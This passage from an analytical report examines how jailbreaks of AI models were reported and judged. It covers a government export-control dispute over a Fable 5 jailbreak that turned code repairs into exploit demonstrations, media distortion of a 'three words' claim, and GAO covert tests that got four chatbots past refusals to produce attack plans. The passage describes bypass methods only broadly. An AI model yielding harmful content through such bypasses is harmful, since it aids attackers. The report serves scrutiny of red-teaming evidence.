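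Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic focused on what the jailbreak produced. It wrote that the flaws listed in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, companies would have to stop releasing new models. The administration was more concerned with the abilities of the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government.

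The report, as its readers have described it, did not show more than a small gap in a filter. The government's reasoning still has some force, because a small gap can be the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

### The only outside reader

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report because Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post dated June 14 in Luta Security's *Insights*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

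By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but produced repairs for it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this normal defensive work and called the order "misguided".

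Moussouris described a test script, but in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on June 30, 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. The two could be the same piece of code, because a script that checks a repair may work by trying to trigger the original flaw. Defenders and attackers can both use such a script, which may be why the two sides described the report so differently.

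Moussouris knows export controls and the reporting of software flaws well. She helped renegotiate an international agreement whose broad wording accidentally restricted defensive security work, and she sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and others cannot check her summary against the text.

Other security experts signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls. The Decoder lists Moussouris, Alex Stamos, Rachel Tobac, Dan Lorenc and Joe Levy among the signatories. They argued that several other models, including a Chinese one, could find the same kinds of flaws. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so the letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought of the policy but almost no evidence of what Amazon had found.

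### Three words and a Chinese connection

The best-known claim about the jailbreak was that it took three words. Kahn (2026) opened a story in Fortune on June 15 by describing "a simple technique that involves just three simple words". The claim goes back to Moussouris, who quoted the short request in her post the day before. Moussouris twice mentioned the manual steps that followed the request, but Kahn's opening leaves them out.

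The same claim spread through The Atlantic. On June 16 Willison (2026) shared a passage from the magazine on a blog about language models. The passage mentioned "further manual steps", but it called the document the White House's report, although Amazon's researchers had written it. Willison later linked to Moussouris's own post and admitted, "I should have gone straight to the source". But Willison still introduced the post as confirmation that the jailbreak "really was" the three words, directly above a quotation that included the manual steps.

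Semafor reported a more serious claim, citing unnamed people, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. In its longer account of June 30, Anthropic attributes the order to Amazon's report and does not mention a Chinese group. The suspicion may have influenced officials, but nobody has confirmed it.

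### How access returned

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the June 26 group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

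In the interval, Anthropic had run the comparison that Amazon's report apparently lacked. It tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome and did not give success rates, but its list of models is specific enough that others could check the result if they obtain Amazon's report.

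Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without weakening the model for defenders. She was wrong that a filter couldn't stop the technique, but Anthropic conceded that it wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the eight models that could produce the demonstration. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

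In return for a smoother relationship, Anthropic offered the government early access to its most capable models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company said researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much skill and repetition it needs, and how easily others could learn it. Such a scale would have given officials and Anthropic specific points to debate in June. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion by Anthropic's account, but it might score fairly high on the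 last by Moussouris's, since repairing code is one of the most ordinary requests to a model.

| Entry | Fable 5 report |
|---|---|
| Date posted | Not public; Amazon took it to officials on June 11, 2026 |
| First coverage | Axios, by June 13, 2026 |
| Release route | Private warning from a company to the government |
| Headline claim | Kahn: the technique involves just three simple words |
| Review status in the story | Unclear |
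| Conditions left out | Several manual steps after the request |
| Review outcome | None known |
| Later test | Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked, but found the same abilities in weaker models |
| Verdict | Qualified |

### The GAO's own tests

Congress could get evidence from GAO as well as from companies and preprints. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked GAO to look into the malicious use of AI, and its investigators tried to misuse chatbots themselves. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated October 16 and became public on November 18, when Mascaro (2026) covered it for the Associated Press in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

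GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots as of April 2026. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing and two to a scenario about the electrical grid. In the spring of 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users. Every platform refused requests, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these barriers with methods that GAO describes as common. Each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

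The investigators then went further than the academic re-tests by consulting experts about which parts of the plans they could safely check and visiting sites. They concluded that the information was viable, but they also found mistakes. Mascaro reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have hidden some of the targets. GAO could show that a plan could help an attacker without proving every detail right, but "viable" does not mean that anyone carried out a full trial.

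GAO ran one test per chatbot, so the results don't establish an attack success rate for any of them. Even if the four tests were comparable, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 percent. The investigators also had hours to rephrase their requests, which allowed many attempts.

The companies objected, among other things, that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). This is their strongest objection, because without a comparison nobody can say how much the chatbots added. Still, a chatbot that chooses a target, a date and a method and assembles them into a plan probably saves an attacker work, even if each fact is public.

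Google noted that the tests involved earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that a paid US account like GAO's had a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of a model by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. GAO withheld its methods and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan, to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore have much the same difficulty checking the findings as they had with the unpublished poems, although GAO, unlike the poetry researchers, had no product or paper to promote.

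The results already figure in plans for a hearing. Hassan, who was due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, announced that one of its first hearings would deal with AI risks. She wants the government to be able to block models that lack adequate safeguards, and wants companies to report illegal activity to the police. Congress commissioned GAO's tests, so her use of them does not show that earlier jailbreak headlines had influenced her.

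### Jailbreak news and public trust

No known survey or experiment isolates the effect of jailbreak coverage on public trust in AI. An ordinary opinion poll could not do so, because a fall in trust after June 2026, for example, might reflect the jailbreak, the government's order, the sudden loss of a popular product, or some unrelated worry about AI.

An experiment would need to randomly assign people to read either a jailbreak story or a story on another subject, then ask both groups how much they trust chatbots, the companies and the researchers. A third group could read the same jailbreak story with the target model, the judge and the number of tries included. The closest existing evidence comes from the COVID-19 experiments on preprint labels and hedging, which measured trust in articles, scientists and vaccines rather than in a product many readers use every day.
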